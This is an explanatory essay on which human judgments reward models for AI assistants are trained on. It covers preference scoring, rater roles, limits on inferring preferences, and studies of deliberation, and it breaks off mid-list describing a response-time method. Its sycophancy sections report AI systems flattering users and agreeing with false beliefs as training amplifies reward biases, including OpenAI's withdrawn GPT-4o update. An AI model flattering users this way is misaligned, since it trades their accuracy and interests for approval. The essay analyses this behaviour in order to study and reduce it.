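# Which human feedback should define the target of preference-based reward learning

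## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which they prefer, fit a score to the answers, and train the system to produce outputs that score well. The most common form for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) described OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as heavily dependent on human-labeled data.

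Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a machine toward a defined goal. An engineer controlling a machine usually has a clear measure of success, but someone training a chat assistant often doesn't. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but no program can settle which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better (Lambert's example). People can still compare the poems, and they generally find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

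One person can give several answers to the same comparison. They may pick one reply in five seconds and another after an hour's thought, and they may wish they had wanted something different from either. The mathematics of reward learning works equally well with any of these answers, so whoever designs the training has to choose which to use.

### From a prompt to a trained system

Developers usually start with a language model that they have already tuned on example prompts and replies. They collect two or more of its replies to a prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, marks the better one. Many interfaces also let the rater record how much better it is. A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale used in some early work on language models forces a choice. Lambert notes that developers reduce these answers to a binary label before training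 the reward model, so a slight preference and a strong one can receive the same label. Consumer products add a cruder signal, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply with no alternative to compare.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on the collected labels. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single numerical score. In the last step, they train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, scoring replies that none of them has read.

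Each label shows only that the rater preferred one reply to the other, and both may be wrong. The rater's reasons, how long the rater took, and whether the rater checked anything are lost unless somebody records them separately.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If reply A has score r(A) and reply B has score r(B), then

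P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Turned around, the formula gives the gap between the scores as the natural logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose raters choose reply A over reply B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between the two scores is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, a choice rate of 90% gives ln 9, about 2.20, and a rate of 25% gives −1.10. The model's predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding ten to every score for a given prompt would change none of them. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good in absolute terms.

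Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the data contain many labels on one pair and the model is flexible enough, the best-fitting reward gap reproduces the observed choice rate. The reward model therefore learns a compressed prediction of how the people in the dataset chose, under the conditions in which they chose.

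Reducing preferences to scores loses a lot of information. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, lists several ways real preferences fit the formula poorly. They drift during labeling, they depend on framing, and they can be circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences. A choice rate of 75% is also ambiguous, since it may come from one wavering person or from averaging over four people, one of whom firmly disagrees.

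Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, trains the language model without a separate reward model. It makes chosen replies more probable, and rejected ones less probable, than they were under the starting model. Because it learns from the same comparisons, usually under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, the developer still has to decide which kind of answer those comparisons should capture.

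### One business plan and three judgments of it

A user pastes a plan for a small café into a chat assistant and asks for an opinion. The plan is weak because it assumes that half of all passers-by will come in and leaves rent out of the budget. One of two possible replies warmly praises the idea and offers to draft the opening announcement. The other objects to the sales forecast and the missing rent. Which reply is better?

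A *quick judgment* is the answer a rater gives at once, without checking, discussion or knowledge of consequences. Here the rater may well prefer the praise, which is pleasant to read and contains no bad news. A *considered judgment* is the answer the same person gives, or would give, after time, relevant information and reflection. Once the user has looked up what a shop on that street costs, the objections may seem more useful.

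A *second-order preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. The user might admit to enjoying praise, expect to keep choosing it, and wish to be someone who wanted the objections. Such a wish can differ from the user's considered judgment. After thinking about the plan for an hour, one person may still prefer encouragement and regret that preference, while another may fully endorse it, perhaps because the plan is a first draft and they need the nerve to write a second. Lambert describes a minority view in economics, associated with Albert Hirschman, that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure partly because people have preferences about their own preferences, and observes that the RLHF process does not reflect this view. The ordinary comparison screen gives users no way to record a second-order preference.

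All three are candidates for the *target*, meaning the standard by which the trained system should do well. Which candidate makes sense depends partly on a separate decision about whether raters answer for themselves, for other users or as judges of fact.

### The target and the evidence for it

A developer may collect quick judgments as evidence of something else, rather than as the target itself. Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal" for this reason. Lambert and colleagues preferred the term "reward model" because it describes something developers optimize against, rather than an accurate picture of human values.

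Using quick labels as evidence of considered judgments is often sensible. They are cheap to collect, and on many comparisons reflection would change nothing. For example, a rater would reject a reply to the café owner in the wrong language with or without time to reflect. But the developer needs some account of how the labels relate to the target, because without one the fitted score is only a prediction of quick choices.

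Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied how people compare short stretches of behavior in a simulated grid world. Most earlier work had assumed that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning that its decisions depart less from the best ones available. In one of their examples, a car is speeding toward a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another car escapes a near-certain crash with a scrape. The first car has the larger sum of rewards because it has no scrape so far, but the second has less regret, and most people would presumably choose it.

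The same click therefore supports different conclusions about what the person wants, depending on how we assume choices relate to reward. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if regret generates the choices, but that this guarantee fails in several settings if summed reward does. Regret also better predicted the choices in the human data they collected. They suspected, but did not test there, that people can judge a decision by its quality or by its outcome, and that training or interface design can push them either way. Someone rating advice to a café owner could likewise judge whether it was sound given what was known or whether it left the user happy.

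*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Claude.ai conversations that had the potential to disempower people in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings at rates above the baseline. The paper leaves open whether short-term user preferences are a poor thing to train on or people have a robust desire to defer to an assistant. The ratings alone cannot settle this, because a thumbs-up is recorded the same way whether the user would later regret it or endorse it.

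### When two kinds of label share one dataset

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of raters choose the flattering reply to the café plan when they answer at once. The formula gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85, in favor of flattery. After reflection only 40% choose it, which gives ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the two sets of labels rank the replies in opposite orders.

If a developer combines equal numbers of both groups of answers in one dataset without marking which is which, the pooled choice rate is 55% and the fitted gap is +0.20, which describes neither group. The fitted gap is slightly below +0.22, the midpoint between the two separate gaps, because pooling averages the choice rates before the formula converts them. The pooled result slightly favors flattery, although the raters turned against it when they had time to think.

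The result depends on the proportion of quick labels. If four in five labels are quick, the pooled rate is 64% and the gap is +0.58. If one in five is quick, the rate is 46% and the gap is −0.16. The ranking flips when quick labels make up a third of the data. A purchasing decision or a surge of feedback from users' phones can push a dataset past that threshold. In this example, the mix of labels determined the target without anyone choosing it.

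*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the general form of this arithmetic. If a fraction f of the labels come from a condition that shifts the choice rate by δ, the pooled rate moves by f × δ. The paper is concerned with raters under sustained psychological strain, and it presents the effect of strain as a hypothesis, with no direct evidence that strain altered the labels behind any particular model. The formula holds for any two conditions, including haste and reflection.

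Collecting more labels of the same mix averages out random errors but does not remove a shift that always points the same way. If raters work in groups that share a schedule or an employer, their answers may also be correlated, which does not change the expected shift but makes it harder to estimate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustration in which 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They stress that nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

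### How optimization enlarges a small bias

A reward gap of +0.20 in favor of flattery corresponds to people choosing the flattering response about 55 times in 100. Developers then train the language model to score well on this reward, which can turn that slight preference into a model that flatters almost every time.

In the standard idealized analysis, the fully trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two replies over the other by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their scores. The weaker the penalty, the larger this multiplier. The table applies this to the café example, for a model that can give only two replies and starts out equally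 likely to give either.

| Labels used | Raters choosing flattery | Score gap | Flattering replies after training, λ = 1 | Flattering replies after training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 70% | +0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| After reflection | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | about 2% |
| Pooled equally | 55% | +0.20 | 55% | about 88% |

At λ = 1, the trained model happens to copy the raters' proportions. At λ = 0.1, the pooled labels produce flattery in almost nine cases out of ten, whereas labels given after reflection would have nearly eliminated it. Much smaller shifts also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a choice rate from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap, which multiplies the odds by 3.3 at λ = 0.1. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the size of the effect in a given system has to be measured.

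Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training increases agreement with a user's false belief when agreeing replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. Under light optimization, this condition reduces to whether agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

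To see how often that happens, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then applied a simple form of optimization that draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made sycophantic answers more frequent on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less frequent on the rest.

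Optimization amplifies whatever bias the scores contain, whether toward flattery or correction, so labels that favor correction would work in the user's interest. Shapira and colleagues note that the reward may not favor agreement even when most comparisons do, because a few comparisons that go overwhelmingly the other way can outweigh many mild wins. They add that the starting model matters, because optimization has little flattery to amplify if the model almost never flatters. In the café example, with the pooled labels and λ = 0.1, a model that begins with 1% flattery ends with about 7%, well below 88%. Shapira and colleagues' experiments used factual questions with known answers, so the results could differ for opinions on a café plan.

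OpenAI met a version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The company thought the changes might have caused the sycophancy in combination. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as explaining that they had weakened the primary reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check." This is a company's account of its own failure and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, but it does describe a shift in the mix of feedback that changed what the system was rewarded for. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said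 it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which a rating given seconds after reading a reply can indicate only indirectly.

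## Deciding what the raters' judgments are for

A rater who picks the warm reply to the café plan might be reporting a personal taste, guessing what the developer wants, or judging which reply would do the user more good. The label is the same in each case. A developer has to settle which of these the raters are doing before choosing between their quick and considered answers.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may *extend* the designers' judgment, answering as the designers would with time to look at every case. They may supply *evidence* about a fact or about what some community believes or prefers. Or they may have *authority* to decide, in which case who they are gives the designers a reason to follow their decision, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

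The raters' role determines what designers should do when they disagree with a label. Suppose the designers want the assistant always to mention the missing rent, but most raters choose the praise. If the raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, their labels are wrong and the designers can correct them. If they are there to give evidence, the designers should ask whether the raters know something the designers don't, perhaps that people stop reading a reply that opens with objections. If the raters have authority, the designers train the assistant to give praise.

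Authority is the hardest of these to establish. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any, and suggests that for a group to have it, its members must be a random or representative sample of the population and the designers must agree to follow their judgments. One could object that the designers still write the questions and set up the process. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them.

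### What each role requires

Coyne draws practical consequences from each role, and they conflict.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine labels on one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or among raters | One verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
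| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | The percentage giving each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

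Agreement among raters is a good sign only if there is one right answer. When raters are meant to represent a divided public, near-unanimity may mean the sample is too narrow, and a developer who drops the dissenters removes some of the views the sample was meant to capture.

Combining several raters' labels into one verdict on a factual question relies on what Coyne calls Condorcet-style reasoning. If each rater is right more often than not, and they err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With eleven raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if haste or flattery leaves each rater right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding raters makes the verdict worse.

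### Quick and considered answers in each role

Coyne's consequences don't extend to how long raters should think. What follows is an inference from the roles.

When raters' judgments are meant to extend the designers' own, a quick answer is good enough if it matches what the designers would say. A developer can test this by comparing quick and slow labels with the designers' labels. But designers can also change their minds on reflection, so if they wrote their reference labels in a hurry, a rater who agrees with them perfectly will repeat their hasty judgments.

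When raters' judgments are used as evidence about a fact, the better answer is the one that is more often true. Raters can spot some errors at a glance, but they have to look up a medication dose. Extra time alone won't help a rater who has no way to check.

Evidence about a community's views may require either immediate reactions or considered judgments. A developer who wants to know whether people will wince at a word when it appears on the screen needs their immediate reactions, which an hour's reflection would distort. But if the developer wants the standard that people would defend to one another, raters need time to consider cases and exceptions.

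If raters have authority as representatives, the feedback that counts should probably be their considered answers, much as jurors hear the evidence before giving a verdict. A developer can give raters time and information before they answer, but if it later discards their answers as hasty, it has started to overrule them.

### Two designs from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The paper acknowledges that the model served the preferences of the raters and of the researchers themselves, who wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had an influence, because their prompts determined what the training covered.

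Their screening of raters fits the extension role. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The team of about 40 contractors then had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt intended, so even in this design the raters were partly giving evidence about somebody else's wishes.

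Extension can go astray when the raters' instructions are provisional. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Using that order in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse, and they had put those off. The training labels therefore extended a provisional instruction, and only the final evaluations reflected the researchers' considered view.

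Anthropic's researchers instead largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, read two replies at each turn, and continued with the better one. To choose which crowdworkers to keep, the researchers assessed the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge its replies well.

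Coyne classifies this design as evidence because the researchers relied on the crowdworkers' discernment and on the "wisdom of the crowd." The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Under extension, that would be a serious failure, but it is harder to interpret if the researchers' judgments are not the standard.

However, the crowdworkers' quick judgments were plainly the wrong evidence about facts, whatever their merits for the rest of the question. The researchers had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, even though clicking a link takes only a few seconds.

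### When one dataset mixes the roles

Coyne argues that some mixtures of roles are incoherent. Authority and extension contradict each other, because screening raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence their authority would rest on. Extension and evidence usually compete, because raters cannot track both the designers' opinion and the facts when the two differ. The exception is when a designer's own aim is to track the facts, in which case the designer should recruit people who are good at tracking them. Evidence and authority can coexist, as in an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts select them.

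Coyne says that a design defeats itself when it mixes roles without such a justification. InstructGPT's question about cultural groups makes most sense if raters know things the researchers don't, yet the other tests favored candidates who agreed with the researchers. Coyne makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, arguing that its researchers diluted the crowdworkers' judgment with their own by running a Slack channel to discuss hard cases. This criticism looks weak, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, and they give the example of raising pay after crowdworkers reported that some models were slow.

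Raters given vague instructions, such as to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, may also not know whether to apply company policy, their own standard or the community's. Coyne takes this wording from InstructGPT, which is a little unfair because the instructions for its final evaluations also define each term with examples and explain how to trade off the three criteria. But in borderline cases, raters were supposed to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters who followed the instructions would therefore switch from the researchers' standard to their own preferences on the comparisons where that standard was least helpful.

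Coyne also worries that a company could say it deferred to experts or the public while quietly keeping control of the labels. It would then appear to share responsibility for harms for which it is still solely responsible.

None of this measures how much mixed roles damage a trained system. Coyne suggests that mixed roles may partly explain low agreement among raters, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters' judgments. The argument is useful even without those experiments, because developers need to know which role the raters have before they can say what counts as a bad label.

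Coyne's remedy is to stop asking for one overall verdict and collect labels separately for each dimension of a reply:

- **Factual accuracy**, such as whether a medication dose is right, calls for evidence from people who know.
- **Offensiveness**, such as whether the system should reproduce offensive words from popular songs, calls for evidence about the community's standards.
- **Style**, such as an excited or a neutral tone, can follow the designers' taste, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks and outsiders have little claim to decide.
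- **Political controversy**, such as whether the system should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, calls for authority. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

The café replies show why separate labels are attractive. Raters might prefer the praising reply's style, including its opening compliment, but judge it less accurate about whether the budget omits rent. A single label would hide that difference. Separate labels would also let the developer collect a quick reaction to the tone and a checked answer about the rent.

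Splitting the judgments by dimension is more expensive, and someone must still decide how much each dimension counts when they conflict. Coyne concedes this and says that designers can again ask whether to set the weights themselves, seek evidence, or let representatives decide. Bai and colleagues also ran into a practical problem when they collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. They asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful reply in one set of conversations and the more harmful reply in the other. The two sets drifted in opposite directions, which the researchers believed made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

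### Why more data cannot make the decision

Developers can't avoid these decisions by watching people for long enough to find out what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone isn't enough to infer their preferences.

They describe a person by two hidden things. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into choices and includes every bias and lapse along the way. An observer sees only the resulting behavior π, so that

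p(R) = π

Many pairs of a planner p and a reward function R produce the same behavior π. Any R fits any π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

A café owner might pick the praise when answering at once and the objections after an hour. All of the following explanations predict exactly those choices.

| Explanation | What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|---|
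| Hasty mistake | Objections | Badly at once, well after an hour |
| Overthinking | Praise | Well at once, badly after an hour |
| Always right | Praise at first, objections later | Always well |
| Always wrong | Objections at first, praise later | Always badly |
| Pure habit | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |

Reversing both what the owner wants and when the owner chooses well turns the "hasty mistake" explanation into the "overthinking" one. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every explanation has a counterpart of this kind. They define the reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R). In the café example, the two explanations are the case for training on considered answers and the case for training on quick ones.

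The proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. The ambiguity is also harmful, unlike the freedom to add ten to every reward score. Without assumptions about the person's rationality, any policy a system follows will do at least half as badly as the worst case under some possible reward function.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for "always right," "always wrong" or "pure habit" needs little more than a description of the behavior. A program for the reversed twin needs only a couple of extra minus signs. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it must specify why an irrelevant number shifts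 what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. So a preference for simplicity is likely to favor the absurd explanations. This last step is a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove. The measure also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

If the developer asked the owner which choice was the mistake, the reply would be one more piece of behavior to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values shift with things as trivial as question order, and that some participants in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

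### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs *normative assumptions* that observation cannot supply. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are more likely to choose the reply with the higher score, which rules out the possibility that raters are always wrong. But it fits quick and considered answers equally well, so it doesn't determine which should define the target.

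To choose "hasty mistake," the developer must also assume that people choose better with more time and information. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a principled version of this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They suggest modeling people as *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and mental effort. On that model, many errors come from saving effort, so decisions made after longer deliberation deserve more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and doubted them. They thought deriving people's biases this way would be extremely difficult in practice. They also thought it would assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they considered certainly false.

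Someone who trusts first impressions could make the opposite assumption, that reflection mostly produces excuses, and call it "overthinking." Evidence from psychology can make one assumption more plausible than the other for a given kind of question, but only if we also assume something about what a good choice looks like.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob and matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show whether her choice depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, as long as the labels in the code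 mean what they appear to mean. Developers have no such code for a human rater, though a written explanation of a choice might be a weak substitute.

The result is less of an obstacle for questions of fact. If a rater says that the café budget includes rent, the developer can check the budget, and can measure whether raters are right more often when they answer immediately or after an hour. This is another reason to separate accuracy from the rest of the judgment. The developer can't check what the owner ultimately wants in this way, and has to defend an assumption instead.

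### Norms for the role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences should not be the target at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and do so differently in different settings. Preferences also change, sometimes through learning and sometimes under pressure. They can be incomplete, as when someone cannot rank poverty in a democracy against comfort without political freedom. And a person can prefer something that others have good reason to refuse. When a person's preferences conflict, we need some further standard to decide which of them counts, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make that standard the target.

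One proposal is that an AI system should meet the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people affected by the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. For a general-purpose system, the norm is the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what the user wants, and it informs the user about hard choices but leaves the decision to them. It doesn't manipulate the user, and it respects their values, which may take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

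On this view, RLHF raters who say which reply is more helpful or truthful are already judging how good it is as a reply of that kind, much as a judge at a dog show can rank a poodle first without wanting one. A system can learn the norm from their labels. But labels can mislead if raters are asked a different question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, but their answers would reveal little about whether the model should generate them, all things considered.

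The café owner's case becomes easier, because a good assistant mentions the missing rent whether or not the owner would enjoy hearing it now or be grateful later. The assistant still has to learn the owner's preferences, such as how blunt to be, but those preferences no longer determine what counts as good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still allow ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

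But somebody has to say what the norms are and whether a particular reply meets them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this. They leave the content of the norms for society to decide, and suggest training assistants on human judgments of ideal assistance. Those judgments can be quick or considered like any others. For example, a person helping to set the norm might say at once that a good assistant doesn't need to encourage a nervous first-time owner before bringing up the rent, and then think differently after reading how several owners took the news.

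The objection does show that raters should be asked a different question. "Which reply would a good assistant send?" is better than "Which do you prefer?" because raters can enjoy the praise in a reply and still judge whether a good assistant would send it. Whether the objection also provides a new target depends on why the norms are binding. If they are binding because people would agree to them after reflection, the target is still a considered judgment, but about assistants in general rather than about two replies. If they are binding because people actually agreed to them, even a hasty agreement counts, and the people who made it have something close to authority in Coyne's sense.

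Setting a norm and applying it are also separate jobs, which may need different people and different amounts of time. Representatives, or a company writing its own principles, could spend months deciding that an assistant must point out large missing costs. A rater could then check in a few seconds whether a reply mentions the rent.

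## Using quick judgments as the target

A developer who takes quick judgments as the target wants the system to produce whatever people prefer on first reading. There is a reasonable case for this target, at least on some questions, though most developers who collect quick labels would probably say they want something better.

One argument for quick judgments is that they cost little to collect. OpenAI said in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in a thousand rated one reply a week, the company would collect half a million labels a week for almost nothing. Spending an hour judging each of one week's replies would take about 250 people a year. A larger set of labels also covers more of the unusual requests that users make.

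Quick judgments also leave developers less room to impose their own views of what people ought to want. A developer who wants considered judgments has to decide how long raters should think and what they should read first, and the developer's views can influence each decision. Someone convinced that the café owner needs to hear objections could keep giving raters rent figures until they agreed. A five-second judgment is harder to steer this way, though the developer still picks the raters and words the question. Preferring quick judgments to considered ones is also a normative assumption, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be derived from observation.

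The argument for quick judgments is strongest for humor, tone and taste. If a user laughs at a limerick and decides an hour later that the rhymes were lazy, the user still got what they asked for. Similarly, whether a greeting sounds cold depends on the reader's immediate impression. Reflection may add nothing to such judgments, and some psychologists have argued that it makes them worse.

### Jams, posters and the trouble with giving reasons

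The best-known evidence is *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams but before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

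In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler argue that analyzing reasons draws attention to criteria that shouldn't matter much, while going through many attributes makes the options look more alike.

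A student who disagrees with a professional jam taster may not have made a mistake. In a follow-up study, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore asked people whether they were happy with what they had chosen. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman learned that she could take one home, and the experimenter left the room while she chose. Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons (95%) took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%).

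An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned and reached 40 of the women. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a standardized scale, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the control group +0.26. Initially, though, the women who gave reasons had rated the posters they took home slightly higher than the control group rated theirs.

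Wilson and colleagues think the merits of the humorous posters were easier to put into words. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. In their view, the women then adopted the opinion their reasons implied, and their usual taste came back over the following weeks as the reasons faded. The effect looked strongest among women who had taken few art courses, as this explanation would predict, but the sample was too small to establish the difference. The explanation also implies that women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster should regret their choice most. Only eight women were in this group, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that such small, self-selected groups can't settle the matter.

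The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks criticize the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. They point out that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. In an early version, five people explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but that is too small a sample to prove much. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written, in case the experimenters were checking for consistency.

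Newell and Shanks also report that many researchers failed to reproduce a related finding, that people make better complex choices if a distraction keeps them from thinking. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four imaginary cars, against 25% of those who deliberated. But in an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option however they made the choice. These results are a reason for caution about any general claim that thinking spoils choices, though they don't refute the jam study, which didn't use distraction.

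*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) gives some further support to the narrower claim about taste. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis asked 32 students to rate the attractiveness of Chinese characters twice, about 50 minutes apart. They told some to think hard and find clear reasons, and others to go with their gut. The deliberators' ratings moved by an average of 7.9 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.8 for the others. The gaps were smaller but in the same direction when 73 students rated paintings and 60 rated jellybeans. The samples were small, and the first two results only just reached statistical significance. The deliberators also took only 4.6 seconds per character in the first session, against 2.4 for the others, and both would count as quick judgments in most labeling work.

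These experiments are better evidence against asking raters for reasons before they choose than for rushing them. The control group in the poster study was under no time pressure and just didn't have to explain themselves before choosing. Wilson and colleagues note that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way, and that people are unlikely to go wrong when their real reasons are easy to state, as with a can opener. So a developer who wants raters' explanations on a matter of taste should probably collect them after the choice.

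The poster study also measured success by how people felt when phoned weeks later, not by their first reaction. The results suggest that a first choice made without giving reasons can be good evidence of what someone will be happy to live with, which is a weaker claim than that the first reaction should itself be the target.

### What response time can add to a label

If a developer wants the rater's first reaction, the time the rater takes may indicate how strong that reaction is, which a binary label doesn't record. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this strength from response times and other clues.

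The method assumes that people answer faster when they have a stronger preference. This assumption is unreliable across a whole dataset, because some people read faster than others and long replies take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within groups of similar cases, such as comparisons by the same rater. They also use only the order of the times and ignore how far apart they are.

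Training then works as follows:

1. For each comparison in the group, the reward model predicts a gap, s, equal to the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one.
2. The developer ranks the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest and places a dummy item, with a fixed gap of zero, at the bottom.
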